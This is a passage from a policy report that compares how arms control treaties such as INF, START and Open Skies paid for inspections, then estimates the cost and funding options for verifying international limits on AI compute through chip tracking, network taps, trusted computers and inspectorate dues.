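START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* kept this division and made it explicit. The host pays for visiting inspectors' meals, lodging and transport. For resident monitors, the protocol lists 13 kinds of cost and charges 11 of them to the visiting side, including lodging, utilities and flights between the point of entry and the factory. The host pays only for medical and other urgent services and for local transport at the point of entry.

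New START had no resident monitors. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host provided meals, lodging and vehicles, and the commander of the visiting plane paid for its servicing.

Open Skies members set their cost rules in a 1992 decision. The English text appears in *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen* (2002), an issue of Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty gazette. Visitors pay for their own meals and lodging, and the host may charge them at most 75 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) per person per day, or about $180. The members added that this should not set a precedent for other arms control agreements. Fuel prices follow the cheapest commercial rate at Cologne Airport each January, so a host cannot profit by overcharging.

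| Cost | INF and START, short visits | INF and START, resident monitors | Open Skies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to the point of entry | Visitor | Visitor | Visitor |
| Fuel for the visiting plane | Visitor | Visitor | Visitor |
| Meals and lodging | Host | Visitor | Visitor, up to a limit |
| Escorts | Host | Host | Host |
| Monitoring equipment | Visitor | Visitor | Owner of the observation plane |
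| Preparing the site for equipment | Not needed | Visitor | Not needed |

Foreign bases need an extra rule for dividing inspection costs. In *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990), the Congressional Budget Office expected that, under a planned treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the country running a base would pay for escorts there. The host country would probably pay for the inspectors' travel, meals and lodging.

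### Settling the accounts

Even without a common budget, each side owes the other for fuel, hotel rooms and electricity. The U.S. Department of State's *Annex 14 Settlement of Accounts* (2002) sets out how START settled these debts. Every three months, each side sent the other an itemised list of what it had provided, and the two sides compared the lists category by category. If they had provided about the same amount of fuel, for example, neither paid. If one had provided more, it billed the other for the difference.

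A government had 30 days to pay a bill and seven days to dispute it. Undisputed bills still unpaid after 180 days began to accrue interest, a rule that might well have helped the OPCW and the IAEA with their late payers. In 1995 the two sides agreed on flat rates for some flights within the host country to avoid haggling. The rates were equal to about $25,000 for a flight carrying monitors and $61,000 for one carrying cargo. Neither side charged for copying missile test data onto tape.

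Once a year, Open Skies members similarly compared what they had provided to one another, and any member that owed money on balance had until 1 March to pay.

A late payment under these rules did little harm. One defence ministry might have to wait for fuel money, but the delay did not threaten the inspectors' salaries, which their own government paid.

### Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty let each side permanently monitor one of the other's missile factories. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, about 700 miles east of Moscow, where the Soviet Union assembled a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah.

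The Congressional Budget Office estimated the treaty's cost to the United States, drawing partly on the first two years of inspections. The amounts are in millions of 2020 dollars.

| Work | At US sites | At Soviet sites |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up factory monitoring, once | 210–220 | 90–100 |
| Factory monitoring, per year | 40–60 | 20–40 |
| First and final inspections of bases, once | 20–110 | 30–50 |
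| Short-notice inspections, per year | 2–20 | 2–4 |
| Destroying missiles or watching their destruction, once | 110–270 | 30–60 |

Including research and management, the treaty cost the United States an estimated $600 million to $1.04 billion in one-time spending and another $70 million to $150 million a year.

At Votkinsk, about 30 Americans worked in shifts of roughly three weeks, which comes to some 11,000 inspector-days a year. Each inspector-day cost about $1,800 to $3,700, well below the OPCW's average for 2023, although that average also covers laboratories and headquarters staff.

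The largest single purchase for Votkinsk was an X-ray scanner called Cargoscan, which cost about $80 million including development. Inspectors used it to check that no banned missile was leaving the factory inside the casing of a permitted one. The Soviet Union used no such scanner at Magna and relied on visual inspection. It also sent many inspectors on ordinary Aeroflot flights, which saved money but gave the Americans more warning. When each side pays for its own inspections, it can decide how much to spend on certainty without having to persuade the other to share the cost.

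### Why being inspected can cost more than inspecting

The visit itself costs the two sides about the same. The Congressional Budget Office estimated staff and transport for a short-notice inspection at $44,000 to $230,000 for the visitor and $36,000 to $230,000 for the host. The host's extra costs come mostly from protecting secrets unrelated to the treaty.

Magna is the clearest example. The US government reportedly spent about $200 million to keep Soviet inspectors from listening in on communications near the plant. This was more than 90% of the cost of setting up monitoring there. Without it, Magna would have cost $10 million to $20 million to set up, far less than Votkinsk.

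Hosting also takes more people than inspecting. A three-week shift needed 50 to 60 Americans to host at Magna, compared with about 30 to inspect at Votkinsk. Escorts had to accompany the Soviet inspectors whenever they left their quarters, and translators had to be available at all times. Guards protected the inspectors and made sure they did not spy.

Hosts also have to prepare for inspections, and preparing for and hosting them can cost more per base than inspecting the other side. The treaty covered 31 American bases and 133 Soviet ones. Preparing for and hosting the first and final inspections cost between $0.6 million and $3.5 million per American base, while inspecting a Soviet base cost $0.2 million to $0.4 million. A host may need to move or cover sensitive equipment, train its staff and hold practice inspections, and it has to do this at every base that inspectors might choose.

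The gap between the cost of carrying out inspections and the cost of hosting them is widest at sites a country has not declared. START was expected to allow 10 to 20 inspections a year of suspect sites in each country, some of them private factories. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying them out would cost the United States $2 million to $4 million a year, while hosting them could cost $2 million to $200 million. Hosting could cost so much partly because the government might have to compensate a factory's owner for lost production, and disruption could cost up to $10 million at a single factory.

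These estimates may exaggerate the difference somewhat. They assume the host pays for fences, roads and the resident inspectors' lodging, but under the INF and START texts the visitor pays for much of this. The figure for destroying missiles also includes the destruction itself, which is a cost of disarming rather than of being inspected. Even without these costs, the host still has to pay for escorts and security.

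### The estimates of 1990 and what followed

In 1990 the United States was negotiating or ratifying five more agreements with the Soviet Union and others. Senators worried that checking them would cost more than disarmament saved, and one asked the Congressional Budget Office to work it out. It estimated these costs for the United States alone, including both inspecting and hosting:

| Agreement | One-time cost | Cost per year |
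|---|---|---|
| START | $820 million–$3.66 billion | $200–780 million |
| Conventional forces in Europe | $210 million–$1.56 billion | $50–200 million |
| Two nuclear test treaties | $170–400 million | $100–200 million |
| US-Soviet chemical weapons agreement | $90–440 million | $30–140 million |
| Total | $1.29–6.06 billion | $380 million–$1.32 billion |

The study projected that the agreements would save about $18 billion a year in military spending, so verification would take up no more than about 7% of the savings once the initial work was finished. It also noted that the economic costs of verification would not necessarily add to the budget. For example, an air force plane carrying inspectors might otherwise have flown the same hours to train its pilots.

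No single budget covered the inspections, so actual spending is harder to establish than the estimates. The main body was the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Pentagon set up in 1988 and merged into the Defense Threat Reduction Agency ten years later. Its work under the INF Treaty, as listed in the U.S. Code, included inspecting sites abroad, escorting foreign teams and supporting the inspectors in Utah. The 1990 study attributed $40 million to $90 million a year of the INF costs to this agency and most of the rest to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

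The problem continued under New START. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Must Demand Details of New START Implementation*, written by critics of the treaty, complained that the 2012 defence budget did not make clear how much implementation would cost. The complaint was fair, because a legislature can see what its country owes the IAEA on one line of a bill, but spending on the country's own inspectors may be scattered across several departments.

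The later history of the agreements suggests that the 1990 estimates were often too high. For START, the study assumed permanent monitoring at four or five factories in each country, and this monitoring made up more than half of the estimated yearly cost. The final treaty provided for permanent monitoring at two Soviet factories and one American one.

The nuclear test treaties are a more extreme case. They limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, a limit both countries had already observed for about 15 years. *U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Treaties Have Downside* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) pointed out that ratifying them would add expensive checks without lowering the limit. The main benefit was precision, since instruments beside the explosion could measure its size to within about 30%, while distant seismic sensors were typically off by 50% or more. The estimate assumed two to six Soviet tests a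 year. But the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October 1990, shortly before the treaties took effect, so the Americans had no Soviet tests to measure.

The study also included a rough guess that verifying a worldwide ban on chemical weapons was unlikely to cost more than about $1 billion a year. The OPCW's whole budget for 2026 is equal to about $70 million in 2020 prices. The two figures cover different things, because the guess included companies' lost production and the OPCW's budget does not. The guess also assumed inspections of 1% to 10% of tens of thousands of chemical plants, whereas OPCW member states approved only 210 industry inspections for 2026.

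In each of these cases, the number of inspections governments eventually agreed to or needed mattered more than the cost of a single inspection. New START allowed each side up to 18 a year. At the 1990 study's prices, sending the inspectors would have cost roughly $0.8 million to $4 million a year, excluding training, management and hosting the other side.

### Two old planes and a treaty

The Open Skies Treaty was an exception because its main cost was equipment. The United States flew its missions with two OC-135Bs, four-engine jets that needed frequent repairs. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Arms Control Implementation* (2019), the jets completed only 65% of their missions on average between 2007 and 2017. They also could not fly far enough to use all the observation time the treaty allowed.

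The Air Force planned to replace them with two small airliners. It budgeted $189.7 million for development and $125 million for procurement, or about $157 million per plane. In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office had expected an observation plane to cost $80 million to $120 million. The new planes would also have needed support for years, and Janes reported that the programme would be worth up to $648 million between 2020 and 2030.

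Flying the planes cost far less than buying new ones. Don Bacon, a congressman from Nebraska, where they were based, put the cost of the OC-135B at $11,093 an hour, according to the news report *Offutt's Open Skies jets headed for desert scrapyard*. At that rate, a mission with, for example, 30 hours of flying would cost about $330,000. If the two new planes had flown ten missions a year for 20 years, buying them would have added almost $1.6 million to each mission.

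The Air Force was fitting its old Open Skies planes with digital cameras. The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet To Fly Open Skies* (2020) reports that the contract grew from $36.6 million in 2016 to $43.9 million by 2020. In 2020, only one plane was certified to fly missions.

When the Senate considered the treaty in 1992 and 1993, some members feared that equipping and operating the planes would cost more than the flights were worth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*. Their concern was reasonable, because American satellites could already photograph most of what the planes would. The United States had to pay for its own planes even though the flights were more useful to allies without satellites, which gained a direct part in watching Russia.

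By 2020, the need to replace the planes had given the United States a reason to decide whether to stay in the treaty. The Air Force had planned to request $76 million for replacements in its next budget, but the version it published in February included no money for them (Arms Control Association, 2020). Defense Secretary Mark Esper told senators that he had "a lot of concerns about the treaty as it stands now", and lawmakers who supported the treaty criticised the omission.

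On 22 May the Trump administration gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations rather than cost. In July the Air Force cancelled the programme to replace its Open Skies aircraft because of the withdrawal, although Congress had already provided $125 million, as The Washington Times (2020) reported. Sirota (2020), in *Air Force officially cancels Open Skies aircraft recap program*, adds that a House spending panel condemned the withdrawal and said it would not let the Pentagon move the money elsewhere.

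The price of new planes was probably not the main reason the US left the treaty, since $315 million is a tiny part of its defence budget. But it gave opponents a practical argument and meant that staying in required a new decision to spend money. The administration dropped the funding three months before it announced the withdrawal.

The Air Force later scrapped both planes and their cameras. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Open Skies Aircraft Destined for Scrapyard* described this as a sign that the United States might not return, even though President Biden had condemned the withdrawal. The treaty would have let the United States borrow another member's plane at a "fair and reasonable" price, so losing the planes made returning harder but not impossible.

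### What this arrangement avoids and what it needs

With no shared budget to vote on, a government can hire more inspectors without asking anyone else to pay. It can also refuse to fund its own inspections, but then it loses the information they provide about the other country, while the other country's inspectors keep coming. By contrast, a state that withholds its dues from the OPCW weakens inspections for every member.

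The arrangement depends on the parties having roughly similar means. START's method of cancelling out similar services works well if both countries send about as many inspectors as they receive, but badly if one can afford 50 visits and the other only five. The richer side would then learn much more, and the poorer side would spend most of its money on escorts.

Similar budgets for inspectors do not make each side's inspections equally effective either. American inspectors knew where to look partly because the United States had satellites. The 1990 study estimated that the most capable type cost about $3 billion each, and that satellites and other remote surveillance together cost many billions a year, much more than inspections would. A country without such systems would have to choose sites with far less information.

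The number of parties also matters. Two countries need only one set of arrangements to inspect each other, but the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention would need 18,528 for every pair to do the same. The Open Skies Treaty kept this manageable for 34 countries by letting them share planes, buy copies of one another's photographs and form groups, as Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg did. Even so, a treaty with many poor members would need a common inspectorate, while an agreement on AI between the United States and China might not.

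Each government also has to keep its legislature willing to pay. The Congressional Budget Office noted that Congress might not fund a treaty before approving it, so the armed forces might have to pay for the first buildings and equipment with money meant for other things. Later, inspectors compete with weapons for money in the same defence budget. A ministry that dislikes a treaty can neglect its inspectors, and the other side has no say.

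Secure funding does not protect inspections from politics. The United States and Russia could easily have afforded to keep inspecting each other under New START, but they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. A dispute over restarting the visits ended with Russia suspending its participation in the treaty in 2023.

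## What verifying limits on AI compute would cost

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the calculations those chips perform. No international body inspects it yet, so any estimate of the cost has to draw on proposals for such a body, equipment prices, and the experience of nuclear and chemical inspectors.

### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would have to find out where advanced chips are and whether anyone is using them for forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe both tasks in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

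Finding the chips needs little new technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could also estimate a chip's position from how quickly it responds to signals from servers around the world, since the delay limits how far away it can be. But a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the responses. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a hidden site may be hard to detect.

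Inspectors at declared sites could also check total computing power, chip models and security measures, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They could be present at some sites at all times.

Checking what the chips do is harder, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or run an existing one. In one method, the data centre logs every job. Inspectors re-run a sample on computers that both sides trust, then work out whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run. Another method is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and limit the data passing between groups. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run.

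The amount of checking needed to verify limits on AI compute depends on the rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a strict rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI. Their draft treaty would ban training runs of more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and that limit. It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip Nvidia launched in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

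At half its theoretical speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The length of a training run is then:

seconds = operations ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵)

| Chips | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 5,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |

The owner of 1,000 unmonitored chips could break the ban in less than two weeks, so a treaty with this limit has to cover fairly small sites.

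In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules for much larger projects, which use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips running for three months would perform about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, 39 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Inspectors enforcing a rule on that scale could ignore most small sites, unless developers split a training run among many of them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency.

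### The few published figures

The main proposals cover methods in much more detail than costs. The outline of MIRI's draft treaty gives a price for the chips but no cost for the inspectors. Harack and colleagues, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, write that some agreements will need "major investments" in verification equipment, but their summary of findings gives no figure. Baker and colleagues' summary lists remaining research, such as work on tamper-proof server cases, but doesn't include its cost.

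Scher and Thiergart describe costs qualitatively. They write that equipment to measure a chip's power use or its communication with other chips "could be somewhat expensive" and might take months or years to mass-produce, though it probably needs no substantially new technology.

The closest thing to an estimate of the total cost is a rough comparison with nuclear inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be less than ten times those of the IAEA's inspections. The paper compares the number of inspections, the number of items examined relative to the size of the world economy, and lost production, but not budgets. For the number of inspections, it compares an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centres with about 2,900 IAEA inspections a year.

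The paper also gives a formula for how many chips inspectors need to examine in a year:

chips to examine = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M ÷ N)

Here p is the desired chance of catching a violation, M is the number of chips involved in it and N is the number of chips in the world. The paper assumes 2.5 billion chips, a deliberately high figure, and a violation involving 10,000 to 100,000 of them. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips.

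If the world has 20 million high-end chips, the formula gives about 4,600 random checks for a violation involving 10,000 chips, 46,000 for one involving 1,000, and 2.9 million for one involving only 16. Random checks are therefore cheap for enforcing rules on large projects, but impractical as the only safeguard when a rule covers a handful of chips.

The most detailed prices are for network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the parts to record all traffic entering or leaving a site with 200,000 chips would cost $885,000. This would buy 300 optical transceivers at $450 each and 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each, enough to handle 100 times the expected traffic. The total is about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

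The taps would send inspectors only a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the company's data, and the company would keep the original. Inspectors could later ask to check a random sample of the originals against their hashes inside a secure room.

Taps inside a data centre cost more because far more data flows there. Cankaya estimates them at 0.3% to 0.5% of the site's cost for the links to data storage, and 0.2% to 1.5% for the optical links between chips. Copper cables inside a rack would be harder still to tap, and would require help from the companies that make the networking parts. These estimates exist only on paper, and Cankaya lists a working prototype among the next steps. Some optical links may not have enough light to spare for a tap.

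Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) gives a target for the cost of verification equipment, not an estimate. It suggests that governments and companies would accept added equipment that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

### An estimate in three cases

The estimate below combines prices from these proposals with round assumptions, but the estimate itself does not appear in any of them. Totals are in dollars at roughly 2026 prices.

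The number of chips is a large uncertainty, because countries have never had to declare them. The estimate assumes 20 million high-end chips in late 2026 and values each at $46,500, the cost per chip at Colossus 1. Together they would be worth $930 billion. The way the chips are spread among sites is also an assumption:

| Group | Sites | Chips | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 10 million | 100,000 |
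| Medium | 900 | 6 million | 6,700 |
| Small | 10,000 | 3 million | 300 |
| Very small | 25,000 | 1 million | 40 |

The low case covers only the 100 large sites. The middle case adds the 900 medium sites, which brings coverage to 80% of the chips and roughly every site with more than 1,000 chips. The high case covers all 36,000 sites, which is close to what a limit of 16 chips would require.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The estimate allows $250,000 a year per resident inspector, including benefits, travel and lodging. That would not attract many top AI engineers, but most resident inspectors would not need that expertise because they would be counting chips, checking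 cables and watching doors.

Ten people can keep two inspectors on duty around the clock all year, for $2.5 million per site. The estimate for a visit is $100,000, somewhat more than the average cost of an OPCW industry inspection, to allow for higher pay.

In the low case, inspectors visit each large site four times a year. In the middle case, resident teams stay at the large sites and other inspectors visit each medium site twice a year. In the high case, all 1,000 large and medium sites have resident teams, and each of the 35,000 smaller sites gets one visit a year.

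Teams of ten also watch 10, 20 or 80 chip factories. Eighty is a high estimate because TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern factories in 2023, and many of those do not make AI chips.

In the low case, the only monitoring devices are taps where cables enter or leave a site, which cost 0.05% of the value of the chips. This is five times Cankaya's price for the parts, to allow for secure enclosures, testing and installation. The middle case adds taps on the links to data storage, bringing the total to 0.5%. The high case also includes taps on the links between chips, bringing the total to 2%. These costs are spread over five years, assuming the devices last about as long as the chips.

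Inspectors need trusted computers to re-run a sample of the jobs. Harack and colleagues suggest using a data centre that both sides have verified. Cankaya would instead put a secure cluster, possibly as small as three racks, inside each monitored site so that confidential data never leaves.

A unit of 256 H100 chips costs about $10 million, so 1,024 chips cost $40 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a building cost of $11.7 million per megawatt. Assuming each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the building adds $18 million, for a total of $58 million. Three racks with 32 chips each would cost $3.75 million at the same price per chip.

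The low case has one shared data centre of 1,024 chips. The middle case adds three racks at each large site. The high case has three racks at every large and medium site, and a shared data centre ten times as big for the remaining sites. These costs are also spread over five years.

For analysis and management, the low case has 200 people at $250,000 each. The middle and high cases have 500 and 2,000 people at $500,000 each, because they rely more on engineers whom AI companies would like to hire.

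Research and development spending of $50 million, $200 million or $500 million a year would be about half, twice or five times what the US National Nuclear Security Administration allotted to domestic safeguards work in 2022.

| Yearly cost, millions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at data centres | 40 | 430 | 6,000 |
| Teams at chip factories | 25 | 50 | 200 |
| Monitoring devices | 47 | 744 | 3,720 |
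| Trusted computers | 12 | 87 | 866 |
| Analysis and management | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Research and development | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| **Total** | **224** | **1,761** | **12,286** |

Resident teams at 100 large sites would cost $250 million a year, only a seventh of the total in the middle case. Seen alone, that figure could be mistaken for the whole budget.

Spreading the cost of the equipment over five years also hides how much money an inspectorate would need at the start. In the middle case, it would have to spend $4.2 billion on devices and trusted computers, most of it before it could verify much.

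The high case may be impossible for reasons other than money. It needs 12,800 permanent staff, before counting the inspectors who make visits.

### Why the smallest site matters so much

These changes to the middle case show how much each assumption matters:

| Change | New yearly total |
|---|---|
| Taps only where cables enter or leave a site | $1.1 billion |
| Visits to 3% of the 35,000 smaller sites each year | $1.9 billion |
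| Twice the cost per resident inspector | $2.1 billion |
| Twice as many chips at the same sites | $2.5 billion |
| Taps on the links between chips as well | $4.0 billion |
| One visit a year to all 35,000 smaller sites | $5.3 billion |

Lowering the minimum size of monitored sites would raise the cost most. Visiting every smaller site to cover the last 20% of the chips would triple the total cost.

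The OPCW visits only about 3% of ordinary chemical plants each year. This approach would work less well for small data centres, because a site with 300 chips could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in 39 days. Even a yearly visit could easily come too late, unless inspectors could check a reliable record of what the chips had been doing.

Simple taps could provide that record. At Cankaya's prices, one programmable chip and two transceivers cost $5,900. Multiplying that by five to allow for installation gives $29,500 per site, or about $207 million a year for 35,000 sites if the taps last five years. Visits to 3% of the sites would bring the total to about $310 million, less than a tenth of the cost of visiting them all. The owner of a small site could still tamper with the tap between visits, and the inspectorate would need a way to detect this.

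The MIRI draft suggests making owners move their chips into fewer places instead. Moving the 4 million chips at smaller sites to new medium-sized ones would create about 600 sites. Visiting each twice a year would cost $120 million. The inspectorate would save billions, but universities, hospitals and small companies would have to move their machines or rent computing power.

A treaty that limits only very large projects could start with a system close to the low case. This would be risky, because half the chips would be outside the system, but inspectors could learn the work at 100 sites instead of 36,000.

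### How better technology would change the bill

Much of the cheap equipment does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and finds that those most useful for a treaty are also the least mature.

One way to verify limits on AI compute is to put a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. In one design, 10,000 small security circuits would use fewer than 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or about 0.5%. If the price of the chip rose in proportion, the meter would add about $156 to an H100 costing $31,250. The main drawback is the delay. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had one.

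Adding equipment to existing chips would be faster. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests replacing a part such as the network card with one that also monitors the chip. It might be easier for an attacker to disconnect such a part than to remove a circuit from the chip itself, so the part may need a secure enclosure.

Until the equipment is ready, an inspectorate would have to rely on people. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and the MIRI draft would at first give inspectors continuing access to chips. The first years of a treaty would therefore need more inspectors than later ones. But the research budget might never fall much. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspection methods to need continuous revision, because AI capabilities change every six to 24 months.

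False alarms could make analysis much more expensive than the estimate assumes. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, in data centres whose owners were cooperating. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day. If the software misjudged 5% of 1 million daily jobs, people or other software would have to recheck 50,000 a day. A cheating state could also disguise its training as other work, and nobody has systematically tested how well the software would detect this.

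### Comparison with the IAEA and with AI investment

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is about $485 million at the exchange rate of November 2026. The low case costs less than half that budget, the middle case 3.6 times the budget, and the high case 25 times the budget.

The IAEA spends about $188 million of its budget on nuclear verification, and the middle case would cost 9.4 times as much. That is just within the tenfold limit in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, but the agreement is partly coincidence, because the paper did not compare budgets and much of the middle-case cost is for devices it did not cover.

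The sums look much smaller compared with what companies spend on AI. If chips worth $930 billion last five years, replacing them costs $186 billion a year. Verification would add 0.1% to that in the low case, 0.9% in the middle case and 6.6% in the high case. It would probably add a smaller percentage to total AI investment, which also includes power supply, research and staff. One year of the middle case would cost about a fifth as much as Colossus 1.

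AI investment is the better comparison for judging whether the world can afford verification. The IAEA's budget is more useful for judging whether governments are likely to pay for it in the usual way, and member states froze that budget for 2026 and 2027. They would be unlikely to approve $1.8 billion a year for a new body without some other source of money.

### What companies would pay

Companies would also have their own costs, which the table does not include. They would lose the value of any training that a treaty banned, but that is a cost of the limit, not of verifying it.

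Companies would need staff to escort the inspectors, answer their questions and keep the records. If each large site needed ten people and each medium site two, at $250,000 per person, companies would spend $700 million a year in the middle case.

Storing the records could be expensive too. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 chips exchanges about 600 gigabits a second with the outside world, or 6.5 million gigabytes a day. Storing a year's records would cost $47 million at an illustrative price of $20 per thousand gigabytes. But much of this traffic is repeated formatting, with about 250 bytes for each piece of a word the model produces, so companies could probably compress it heavily. If they compressed it to a tenth of its size, storage for all the sites in the middle case would cost about $380 million a year.

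Physical checks on the chips would cost companies little. Under the assumptions of the 2023 comparison, inspectors would examine 4,600 chips a year, and each examination would put 100 chips out of use for a day. A chip that costs $46,500 and lasts five years costs about $25 a day, so the lost time would be worth about $12 million a year.

These three costs come to about $1.1 billion a year, or 62% of the inspectorate's spending in the middle case. Delays could cost more than all three combined. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value.

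At that rate, a one-month delay costs about $42 million. In the middle case, monitoring devices for the same site would cost about $16 million. If waiting for inspectors delayed 100 such sites by a month, their owners would lose $4.2 billion, more than twice the inspectorate's yearly budget.

An inspectorate could prevent most of that loss by approving plans early and installing its devices while a site is under construction. If governments cut its staff, companies might lose far more from the delays than governments would save on salaries.

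The income companies would lose to faulty equipment is also hard to estimate. Cankaya describes a company that earns $100,000 a day from a group of 256 chips and would lose that income whenever a faulty tap cut the connection. The figure assumes that the group is fully used and that every customer pays the same price, but the risk of such losses explains why companies would want spare taps and a say in their design.

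A leak could cost even more. A company's trained models and code may be worth more than the building that houses them, and inspectors from a rival country would be working nearby. The United States reportedly spent about $200 million protecting secrets at the Magna missile factory. If governments spent that much at each of just 20 of the 100 large data centres, the total would be $4 billion, almost as much as all the equipment in the middle case.

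## Who could pay for AI verification

Proposals for international limits on AI cover what inspectors would check in far more detail than who would pay them. The paper by Harack and colleagues has sections on inspectors, hardware and the choice of institution, but none on funding. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) sets out five phases for building an AI version of the IAEA, but has no section on its budget. The abstract of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, does not mention money.

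### Two drafts with a funding clause

Two closely related draft treaties specify who would pay, but they differ almost completely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. It would require all parties to pay assessed contributions on a scale derived from the UN's, with a 15-member Executive Council setting the lowest and highest rates. Governments could also contribute voluntarily to safety research and training, but the draft does not list inspections as a purpose for these contributions. The Council would usually decide by simple majority and without vetoes, so eight governments could set a ceiling that the United States thought too high.

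Scher and colleagues propose charging only the members of their Executive Council, which at first would be the United States and China. The two would agree on how to split the cost, and either could block a budget. Other parties would pay nothing and have no vote on spending, and a government that wanted a veto would have to start paying.

The drafts would also fail in different ways if inspectors ran short of money. Both require approval for medium-sized training runs. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets a run go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, so an understaffed agency could let runs through unchecked unless it kept asking for more time. Scher and colleagues' draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to both approve each run in writing, at the site. If either government stopped paying its inspectors, nobody could approve runs on its behalf, and these runs would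 have to stop everywhere. The second rule is safer, but it would let a government hold up its rival's research by neglecting its own inspectors.

Some officials have proposed international AI funds, but to spread the technology's benefits rather than to pay for verification. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led France's AI summit, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

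### Dues by income or by compute

Suppose a new inspectorate needs $500 million a year and every UN member joins. That budget would be slightly more than the IAEA's regular budget and about twice the cost of checking only the largest data centres. The inspectorate would bill governments, as the IAEA does, and could divide the cost among them according to national income or AI compute.

The shares by income come from the UN scale. For compute, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only a small part of the world's capacity. The table shows the yearly bills in millions of dollars.

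| Rule | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | 110 | 100 | 290 |
| Share of AI compute | 375 | 75 | 50 |
| Share of AI compute, with a 22% ceiling | 110 | 110 | 280 |
| Only the US and China pay, in proportion to their UN rates | 262 | 238 | 0 |
| Only the US and China pay, in proportion to their compute | 417 | 83 | 0 |

Charging members by compute instead of income would more than triple the United States' contribution and cut China's by a quarter. The other members would pay $240 million less in total. This is fair in that the countries with the most chips create most of the verification work, but the United States would owe about three times what it owes the IAEA for 2026.

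The UN's 22% ceiling would undo nearly all of the change. The other members would have to cover what the United States no longer paid, which would push China up to the ceiling too. Both countries would then pay 22%, although the United States has five times as much compute as China. The rest of the world would pay 56% of the budget while having only 10% of the compute. Dues based on compute therefore make sense only if members accept that one country will pay most of the budget.

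Compute dues would give the United States a great deal of power over the inspectors. If it withheld its dues and everyone else paid in January, the money would last 9.4 months under the UN scale but only three months under compute dues. To operate for a full year without American money, the inspectorate would need a reserve of $375 million under compute dues, compared with $110 million under the UN scale.

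Members would also have to agree on how to measure compute. Scher and colleagues propose that governments submit a register of their larger groups of chips and update it at least every 90 days. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the custodians of AI hardware report how much computation it performs, both to their own government and to an international agency. Either set of figures could be the basis for dues.

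A charge to fund AI verification would probably work better if it were based on the number of chips rather than the amount of computation. Findlay points out that Japan took all its reactors offline after the Fukushima accident in 2011, so a charge on nuclear electricity would have fallen to zero while the IAEA still had to safeguard the reactors. Inspectors would have to watch idle chips too, because the owner could switch them on at any time.

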